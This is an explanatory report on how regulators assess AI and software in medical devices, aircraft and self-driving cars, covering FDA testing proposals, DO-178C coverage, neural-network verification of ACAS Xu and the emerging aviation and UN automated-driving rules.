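The FDA's approach differs most from draft Annex 22 in its test of robustness, which measures variation instead of forbidding it. A company would run each test several times, reorder the record and rephrase the request. Ten drafts can differ in wording, or even in the order of their advice, as long as the doses agree.

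The answers to a public test set may be in a model's training data, many models may already score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA therefore suggests that independent third parties might maintain the tests. It would also want any judge of open-ended answers, including another language model, to be independent of the company and of the model's developer.

### Five ways to confirm performance

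A good benchmark score cannot show how software works in a busy hospital, so the FDA adds clinical confirmation. It describes five methods for this, ordered by increasing rigour and patient exposure to the software.

In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the software on the records of real patients who have already gone home. Reviewers can compare its drafts with the instructions those patients received. This is quick and exposes nobody to a mistake, but old records cannot show how a doctor would have edited the drafts.

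In shadow deployment, the software runs during live care, but staff do not see its output. The discharge software would have to handle unfinished notes and last-minute changes of medicine, which tests on tidy archived records can easily miss. Because nobody acts on the drafts, the method still does not test how doctors use them.

In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients. This method suits a chatbot better than a drafting tool, but actors could read the instructions and say which tablets they would take that evening.

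In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the software's outputs in real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the software produced them. Specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions in much the same way in 1979. Since there is no single correct set of instructions, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel or with a typical clinician's work. The choice matters because software could match the typical clinician and still fall short of the panel.

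A prospective study follows patients while clinicians use the software, and may randomly assign patients to care with or without it. Only such a study could show whether patients took the right doses or returned to hospital less often. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if a company monitors its product closely after release. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which had urged the FDA to adopt this approach, argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients. It says monitoring finds failures nobody predicted and costs companies less at the start.

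This is a fair point about evidence, but patients are exposed to the risk while the evidence is collected. If a company tests 300 drafts and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 drafts without a serious error, so suppose it offers to collect the rest after release. If the true rate is 0.5%, the software has a 22% chance of passing the first test. Clinicians who then review 100 drafts a week have an 87% chance of finding at least one serious error within four weeks. But if hospitals use 20,000 drafts a week, about 400 drafts with serious errors will have appeared in that time, and doctors will have caught only some of them.

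The trade is easier to defend where errors can be reversed and the company can withdraw the software quickly. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that existing guidance already allows data gathered after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the FDA has been reluctant to rely on such data.

Monitoring also has to detect changes that the device company did not make, such as a supplier's update to the underlying language model. The FDA asks how companies should detect and evaluate such updates and mentions change control plans as a possible way to manage expected changes.

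The FDA paper also suggests voluntary master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. A developer would give the FDA confidential information about a model's design, training data, known failures in healthcare and how updates will be announced. With the developer's permission, device companies could refer to the file in their own applications. Having a file would not mean the model was approved for any use, and the device company would still have to test its product. The FDA recognises that developers may see little reason to take part. A hospital supplier might have more influence by refusing to buy a model unless the developer promises advance notice of updates.

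### Requirements, legal powers and examinations

Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for discussing pass marks without explaining how to write the design inputs that should determine them. Some inputs for discharge instructions are easy, such as the requirement that every drug and dose match the approved list, which a conventional program can check each time. Others, such as "the patient can understand the instructions", need a measure and a threshold before anyone can test them. Comparison with a typical clinician provides a threshold but doesn't specify which qualities matter. Lenz also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. This makes the lack of guidance on design inputs more noticeable, because verification has always started from written requirements.

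One way to narrow the problem is to give the language model less to decide. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, had a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol. A company can write ordinary requirements for the protocol and use statistical tests only for the conversation.

The paper also explicitly leaves open whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under existing law. Lenz believes that the suggestions about testing before release fit current processes, but that those about monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

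The comparison with doctors has a deeper weakness, because a medical exam can be short only if its designers know which skills go together in people. Someone who can explain how to treat heart failure can almost certainly copy a dose correctly. A language model might explain the treatment well and then list a drug that the hospital had stopped, so a high score in one skill is weaker evidence about its other skills. The FDA's list partly answers this objection because it includes a check that nobody runs on doctors, which is whether the answer stays the same when the record is reordered. But the list can cover only the failures that the FDA thought of, which is one of the better arguments for shadow deployment and for monitoring after release.

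### The public comments

More than 500 people and organisations had commented by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice differed widely. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It warned that companies might otherwise describe similar products differently. It opposed using the axes as an unofficial new system of device classes or presuming that software for patients is riskier. It also preferred tests of specific tasks to claims about general "competency", which could imply that a system has human-like abilities. This preference is sound, and the FDA would lose little by adopting it, because most of its ten elements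 already break down into tasks.

In an earlier consultation on AI performance, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed opposed universal requirements for monitoring after release and favoured existing quality rules, according to MedTech Dive. Companies that share this view may not welcome easier approval if it brings heavier duties later.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Drapeau takes nearly the opposite view of drug factories, where the person who signs a record remains accountable for it, whatever software drafted it. For discharge instructions, the providers have the stronger case on errors that a doctor could find only by rereading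 the whole record, since the software is supposed to save that work. Their case is weaker when a doctor approves a dose that contradicts the medication list on the same screen.

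## Certifying aircraft software

A hospital can check a few thousand drafts of its discharge instructions to show that serious errors are rarer than one in a thousand. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy a large aircraft to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run enough tests to show that. They therefore rely heavily on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators accept it as one way of complying with the law, and developers of airliner software almost always use it.

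### From requirements to code

Engineers first assess how bad the consequences would be if the software failed. The answer determines its assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate of that effect per flight hour | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
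| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as minor injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Not relevant here | No requirement |
| E | None | None | Outside the standard |

The rates come from the safety rules for large aeroplanes and apply to whole systems, such as the flight controls. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. Instead, it requires developers to meet more objectives at higher levels, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, and requires more checks by someone other than the author.

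At level A, developers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements, then break these down into low-level requirements. The low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Developers must also be able to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it is "extraneous", and that certifiers treat it as a fault even if it works.

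This ban covers even code that works perfectly. Suppose a programmer leaves a shortcut in a cockpit display that restarts the screen when someone presses two buttons together. The safety assessment did not consider what would happen if a pilot triggered it during a landing.

These demands come from software engineering, not expert systems. RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 for conventional avionics programs, and its chain of documents resembles the scheme that Rushby says expert systems fitted badly. The EU's aviation safety agency still treats expert systems as new. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities lists "logic- or knowledge-based AI" among emerging technologies, together with large language models (EASA, 2026). If the existing standards had been based on expert systems, rule-based AI would presumably not need new guidance.

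### Four tests for three conditions

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. If no test runs a line, the developers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the line may be extraneous.

The strictest measure, for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In an invented example, software controls the ground spoilers, the panels on the wings that press an aircraft onto the runway after it lands. The software raises them if the pilot has armed them (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)".

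There are eight combinations of true and false. A single test in which the decision is true runs the line that raises the spoilers, which is enough for statement coverage. Decision coverage takes two tests, one for each outcome. For MC/DC, developers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels | C: right wheels | Correct result |
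|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Raise |
| 2 | False | True | False | Keep down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Keep down |
| 4 | True | False | True | Raise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with 20 conditions might need 21 tests instead of the 1,048,576 needed to cover every combination.

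If the programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would pass but test 4 would fail. But if the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", all four tests would pass. That program raises the spoilers whenever there is weight on the right wheels, even if the pilot has not armed them. Replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true would catch the error and still satisfy MC/DC. Full coverage therefore does not prove that a program is correct. It works best when the requirements prompt the right tests, as the requirement "never raise the spoilers unless armed" would here.

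### Full coverage of a neural network

The program that runs a simple neural network is short. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. It then repeats this for the next layer.

As with the feeding-tube software, one input is enough to run the code. The only decision that depends on the input is whether a total is negative. In a network with hundreds of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so a single test exercises both outcomes. Because the decision has only one condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC, the standard for software whose failure could destroy an airliner.

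If every weight were replaced with a random number, the network's outputs would become nonsense, but the program would be the same and the test would still give full coverage. This is because coverage measures code, and a neural network's decisions, unlike the spoiler program's, are in its weights, which are data. DO-178C requires developers to verify data files that affect how a program behaves, but no requirement can specify what an individual weight should be.

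Researchers have tried to find a better measure than code coverage. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Ten random inputs gave full code coverage of their networks but activated no more than 34% of the neurons, so neuron coverage required more tests. But Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that increasing neuron coverage produced tests that found fewer defects and looked less natural.

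### Three billion hours

Developers could ignore the program's structure and simply run it for long enough to show that it rarely fails. Suppose that failures occur at random with an average rate of p per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, developers need a test so long that a system with rate p would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

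e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that is about three billion hours without a failure. A hundred test aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 8,000 years. A single failure would lengthen the test, and any change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart it. (The same formula limits what road-test mileage can show about self-driving cars.)

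Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for t hours without a failure, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

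The case for redundancy assumes that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence means both should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They ran a million tests on 27 programs that students at two universities had written from the same specification. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance, because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

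Aviation regulators therefore relied on evidence about process and design. If developers state exactly what the software must do, trace every line to a requirement and have someone else check the work, the software should contain fewer errors. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. When RTCA prepared the 1992 version, it considered methods of estimating software failure rates and found none it could trust at the level required.

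The value of process evidence also depends on the quality of the requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, a control program repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. The software largely did what its requirements specified, so perfect traceability would not have prevented the crashes.

### A table of advice in 45 networks

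Collision avoidance for drones is the most studied use of neural networks that might have to meet these standards. The ACAS Xu system tracks another aircraft, the "intruder", and advises the drone whether to turn. Its designers modelled possible encounters mathematically and used a computer to calculate the best advice for each. The resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many avionics computers.

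In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table of an early prototype, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values). Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

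Between the inputs and the scores are six layers of 50 neurons. The number of weights, including one constant for each neuron, is

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

The 45 networks together have about 599,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Unlike most learned systems, ACAS Xu has a traditional specification, a table that gives the right answer for millions of encounters. Developers can compare the networks with every entry, but real encounters fall between the entries, where a network might behave unexpectedly.

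### What Reluplex could prove

A formal verifier can prove that a property holds for every encounter in a range, whereas a test checks one encounter at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier for networks of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017) and tried it on ACAS Xu.

The method depends on the fact that each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its total through unchanged. A network of two neurons is enough to show how this helps:

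y = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the developers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 2. If both neurons are off, x is at most 0 and y is 0. If only the first is on, x is between 0 and 1 and y equals x. If both are on, x is between 1 and 2 and y equals 2 − x, which is at most 1. The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, so these cases cover every value of x in the range, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

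Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, which computers handle easily. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving neurons undecided for as long as possible and discarding impossible combinations in groups.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties the networks should have. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice should never be "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. In other cases it found a counterexample, a specific encounter in which a network broke the rule. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been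 a weak left turn, one network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn, but for some inputs it did neither. Some proofs took more than a day, and Reluplex ran out of time on a few.

A proof of this kind is far stronger than a test, but it covers only the property that someone thought to write down. Ten properties leave most of the advice in the table unverified. A proof may also be based on slightly different arithmetic from that of the aircraft's computer, which rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding can make a network fail on inputs for which a verifier had declared it safe.

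The most important omission is that Reluplex checks the advice at only one moment, while a collision results from many pieces of advice in succession. Bak and Tran studied whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

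*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a practical compromise that uses the networks where they agree with the table and keeps the original entries where they might not. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but certifiers can handle the table in the usual way. The design depends on having a table to fall back on.

### The EASA and Daedalean reports

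A camera used to find a runway has no such table. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, used this example in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). As with misplaced feeding tubes, the developers must rely on labelled images instead of a written definition.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests covering larger parts of the system up the right. EASA and Daedalean extended it to a W, adding steps for collecting data, training the model and checking what it has learned. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which presents hardware for running neural networks, describes a forthcoming aviation standard that uses the same shape. The first V covers the model's design and validation, and the second covers its implementation and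 verification on the aircraft's computer.

Much of DO-178C still applies in the second V. Once training has finished, an exact description of the model gives every weight and operation, and the flight software must implement that description. Programmers can trace code to it as they would to any low-level requirement, and testers can compare the software's outputs with the model's. Traceability fails only between the requirement to find runways and the weights that are supposed to meet it.

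EASA and Daedalean looked to statistics to cover that gap. Suppose the developers test a finished model on n independent photographs that they did not use in training. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate will be within ε of the true one with at least 95% probability if

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

This takes about 18,400 photographs for a margin of one percentage point and 1.84 million for a tenth of a point. Other bounds use only the training data, but they are usually too loose to be of much use for large networks.

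Even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than one in a billion. Combining several frames from the same approach could close the gap if errors were independent. A model that misses the runway in 1% of frames would then miss it in five consecutive frames only once in 10 billion. But successive frames are nearly identical, and haze that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next. Knight and Leveson exposed the same mistaken assumption of independence in redundant programs.

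In 2021, EASA and Daedalean published a second report, on a camera that detects other aircraft, which also covered hardware and explainability. EASA then commissioned a research project on representative data, generalisation (how well a model performs on new data) and robustness. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's results will support the agency's work on new rules.

### Requirements for data instead of code

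EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the American regulator, lists three ways existing standards do not suit learned models. Those standards assume that engineers work from knowledge, that people design software other people can understand, and that source code traces to functional requirements. The slides call the old approach "knowledge-based engineering" and explain it as requirements and models, though the phrase might suggest expert systems.

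Zietsman summarises the draft as three substitutions:

- Developers show that they have covered the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, instead of showing that the requirements are complete.
- They trace the model to its data and training instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement.
- They give statistical bounds on performance instead of showing that each function behaves exactly as specified.

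Covering the operating domain with data is harder than listing the conditions in it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two requirements in EASA's guidance. The data must be complete, so that they include the possible combinations of conditions, and representative, so that conditions occur in realistic proportions. Most research deals with completeness, and no full process yet satisfies both requirements.

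The two demands can conflict. If one landing in 1,000 is in snow at dusk, a representative set of 20,000 photographs includes about 20 taken in those conditions. The model could fail on half of these and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. A complete set would need many more such photographs, but the model's overall error rate on that set would no longer reflect ordinary flying. Developers can report both figures, or weight the results by how common each condition is.

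EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking whether each contains enough data, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). An ACAS Xu network with five inputs, each divided into ten intervals, has 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. The runway camera might depend on 12 conditions, such as haze, the height of the sun and the width of the runway. Dividing each condition into only five intervals gives 244 million boxes. Some describe conditions that cannot occur together, but developers could photograph only a tiny share of the rest. Somebody also has to choose the conditions. If nobody thinks of wet tarmac reflecting the sun, the model may still fail even if every box has enough data.

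The models that ED-324 covers are locked and therefore repeatable, but certifiers still cannot trace their outputs to requirements. Zietsman partly blames non-determinism for the breakdown of traceability, and *WG-114*, the page of EUROCAE's AI working group, refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Both accounts are misleading for these locked models.

According to the slides, a deployed model is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but safety depends on performance thresholds and acceptable errors. "Correct" must therefore mean that the model has met its threshold. A runway detector that is correct in this sense may still miss one runway in 1,000, so the engineers who design the rest of the aircraft have to plan for these misses, perhaps by checking the camera against satellite navigation.

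### The limit at level C

The August 2025 draft standard covered crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control systems. It applied only to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and the model could not keep learning in service. The draft was also limited to level C or its equivalents for ground systems, so developers could not use it for software placed above that level because a failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

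SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit as a precaution against a new technology. It also falls roughly where testing becomes practical. For the level C rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the formula requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete these in 300 days, but would need 82 years for the level B rate. Statistical evidence can replace much of the evidence that traceability used to provide below the limit, but neither kind is enough for a learned model above it.

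The limit probably excludes collision avoidance, the best-known example. Collision-avoidance software on airliners is generally level B, so a similar function that relied entirely on neural networks could not use the first edition of ED-324. Designers might avoid the limit by pairing the network with a conventional safeguard, as Damour and colleagues did with the table, so that an error in the network alone has milder consequences.

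The draft leaves out human factors and information security. Omitting human factors matters because a system that only advises a pilot may qualify for a lower level on the assumption that the pilot will catch its mistakes. In the experiments with doctors, people often missed the system's mistakes. EASA similarly says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, training and a way to take over.

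### What regulators have published so far

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Its levels are based on the human's role, whereas those in DO-178C are based on the effect of a failure. Level 1 AI assists people, level 2 cooperates with them and may act under their oversight, and level 3 works with little or no human intervention. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2.

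EASA's proposal also covers only some AI techniques. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, generative AI and knowledge-based systems for later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will at first restrict how critical the systems can be and will not allow safety-related ones to keep learning once in use.

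| Document | Status | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE and EUROCAE statement of concerns (AIR6988 / ER-022) | Published April 2021 | Reviews existing standards and plans a new one |
| SAE and EUROCAE taxonomy (AIR6987 / ER-027) | Published December 2024 | Defines terms, with no guidance or objectives |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning, fixed models, up to level C |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | AI levels 1 and 2, no learning in safety-related use |
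| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published for comment June 2026 | Exploratory guidance, not a rule |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published 2024 | Guiding principles, not certification requirements |

By late 2026 the joint committee had published two background reports, but no standard that a manufacturer could follow. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and hoped to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026. EUROCAE later listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE also planned separate reports on human factors and information security for the same date, and one on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The drafters of ED-324 expect regulators to accept the finished standard as a way of complying with the new rules, as they do with DO-178C.

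Those rules are not ready either. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the concept paper goes further than either proposal by adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes expert systems) and level 3 systems, where the human may be elsewhere or absent.

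The FAA, which regulates civil aviation in the United States, attributes the problem in its roadmap to systems that gain their abilities "by learning rather than design". The roadmap treats models that have finished learning separately from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on the work of the agency's chief adviser on machine learning, states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

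## Approving self-driving vehicles

In the United States, one person dies for roughly every 90 million miles of driving, or about every three million hours at 30 miles an hour. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. Because fatal road crashes are so much more frequent, crash statistics can be used to learn much more about a self-driving car than flight records could about an airliner's controls. But these statistics become available only once the car is on the road. Until then, carmakers depend on standards that assume a written specification.

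### Coded rules and learned driving

Traffic law is a list of rules, so engineers can program much of it directly. In the older design, learned models find the lanes, lights and other road users, and a planner proposes paths for the next few seconds. Hand-written constraints then reject any path that would break a rule, for example by crossing the stop line on red. In an end-to-end design, one model turns camera images into steering and braking. Its developers train it on recordings of human drivers, so it may learn to stop at red lights although nobody wrote that rule, and it may also learn the drivers' bad habits.

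Coded rules can also be bad. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through all-way stops when it detected no other traffic. Tesla had written down the conditions for these rolling stops, including a top speed of 5.6 miles an hour, so the regulator could object to them and Tesla could switch the feature off. If an end-to-end model had learned the same behavior, its developers would have had to retrain it or add a coded constraint, then test whether the behavior was gone.

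German and EU law is formally neutral between these designs, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, however it works. But courts judge a design largely by weighing the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent, and Lerch argues in *All Agents Created Equal?* that this test is harder on coded rules.

Suppose two cars run a red light and injure someone. The first did so because of a programmer's mistake in one line of code. Correcting the mistake would have cost almost nothing, so a court would probably find a defect, and the manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it. The second car ran the light because its learned model misclassified the signal, and the manufacturer might avoid liability by showing that it had tested the model enough. Lerch worries that companies will choose learned models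 partly to escape the stricter scrutiny applied to hand-written code.

The incentive may be weaker than Lerch fears. Lerch's article discusses a 2022 proposal for a new Product Liability Directive. The final directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a court to presume a defect if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This should help people injured by a neural network more than those injured by an obvious coding error.

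German road law may also limit manufacturers' choice of design. If an autonomous car could continue only by breaking traffic rules, it must enter a "risk-minimal" state, typically by stopping somewhere safe. Lerch proposes that manufacturers explicitly code any behaviour the law requires in this way, because training can make it likely but not certain. Lerch acknowledges that nobody expects a car's brakes to work every time, but a correct program, unlike a perfect brake, is usually affordable.

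However, a coded rule often depends on learned inputs. Suppose a rule forbids the car from crossing the stop line on red, but the detector misses one red light in 10,000. The car will still run some red lights, because the code can apply the rule only when the car detects the light.

### Harm without a malfunction

The main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, meaning that it doesn't behave as its designers intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether people could avoid that harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers trace safety requirements to the design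 and the tests, and at level D the standard strongly recommends MC/DC, the coverage measure used for the most critical aircraft software.

This works well for a cracked sensor or a programming error. But suppose a pedestrian in an inflatable costume steps into the road. The detector gives a 30% probability that the shape is a pedestrian, the threshold for braking is 50%, and the car drives on even though nothing has broken. The camera is clean, the processor carries out every instruction correctly, and the weights are the ones the manufacturer released.

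Whether missing a pedestrian in a costume is a malfunction depends on how the developers wrote the requirement. If they required the system to "detect every pedestrian", every miss is a malfunction, and no learned detector is likely to comply. Under a requirement to "detect 99.9% of pedestrians", this miss may be among the permitted 0.1%. Neither requirement would lead an engineer to consider costumes.

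ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of case, in which a function works as built but is not good enough, either because the specification overlooked a situation or the system performs poorly in one. In the standard's terms, the costume is a triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by improving the function or restricting where the car drives, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests.

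The search is slow if there are many rare conditions. Suppose the car mishandles 1,000 different conditions, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. Together they cause a hazard about every 10,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, developers would encounter about 95 of them. If they fixed all 95, the car would still meet a hazard about every 11,000 miles.

ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Developers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking after release. For the pedestrian detector, they might ask whether the training images include people whose outlines do not look human, but they would still have to decide how many such images are enough.

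### Prescribed tests, safety cases and self-certification

All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulators have their own ways of deciding whether a car may drive itself.

| | UN Regulation 157 | New UN rules on automated driving | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lane-keeping systems, mainly on motorways | The whole driving task | Any system |
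| Decision before sale | An approval authority | An approval authority, in countries that use UN approvals | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle |
| Main evidence | Prescribed tests and an audit | Safety management system, safety case and tests | Compliance with federal vehicle standards |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2021 | Voted through in June 2026, UN Regulation not yet in force | In force, with crash reporting since 2021 |

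UN Regulation 157 sets some of its requirements as numbers. For example, another vehicle may cut in front of the car while travelling v metres per second more slowly. If the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If v is 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. An examiner can test this on a track without knowing whether the braking is coded or learned. But a few successful tests are weaker evidence about a learned controller, which might pass with gaps of 12 and 15 metres and fail at 13.

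A fixed set of tests is reasonable for keeping a lane on a motorway, but city driving involves too many situations for such a set to cover. The new UN rules therefore rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and reports from cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. The safety management system must cover the car's whole life and pass an audit, as UN News (2026) reports. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

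The rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than setting what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a "single, bright-line performance metric". Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and lets manufacturers choose how to apply it if they explain their choice. This suits learned systems, but two companies could choose very different imaginary drivers, and an authority would have to judge whether each was careful enough.

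End-to-end models also make a safety case harder to divide. In a car with separate components, developers can set one target for detecting pedestrians and another for braking after detection. A single model may have no clear boundary between detection and braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group's agenda for 7–11 December 2026 includes both end-to-end systems and the subject of ISO 21448.

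### What is in force

Governments voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026, but no manufacturer can yet obtain an approval under them. There were two votes because the rules belong to two international agreements, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains.

Under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals, the rules take the form of a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will become law unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, so it should take effect around the end of January 2027.

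Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, the rules are a Global Technical Regulation, which has no effect on manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. In January the American representative said the United States would publish the draft for public comment, and the Chinese representative described a national regulation with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Amendments to dozens of existing regulations, including Regulation 157, were also on the agenda for the June meeting, according to a paper from the Council of the EU.

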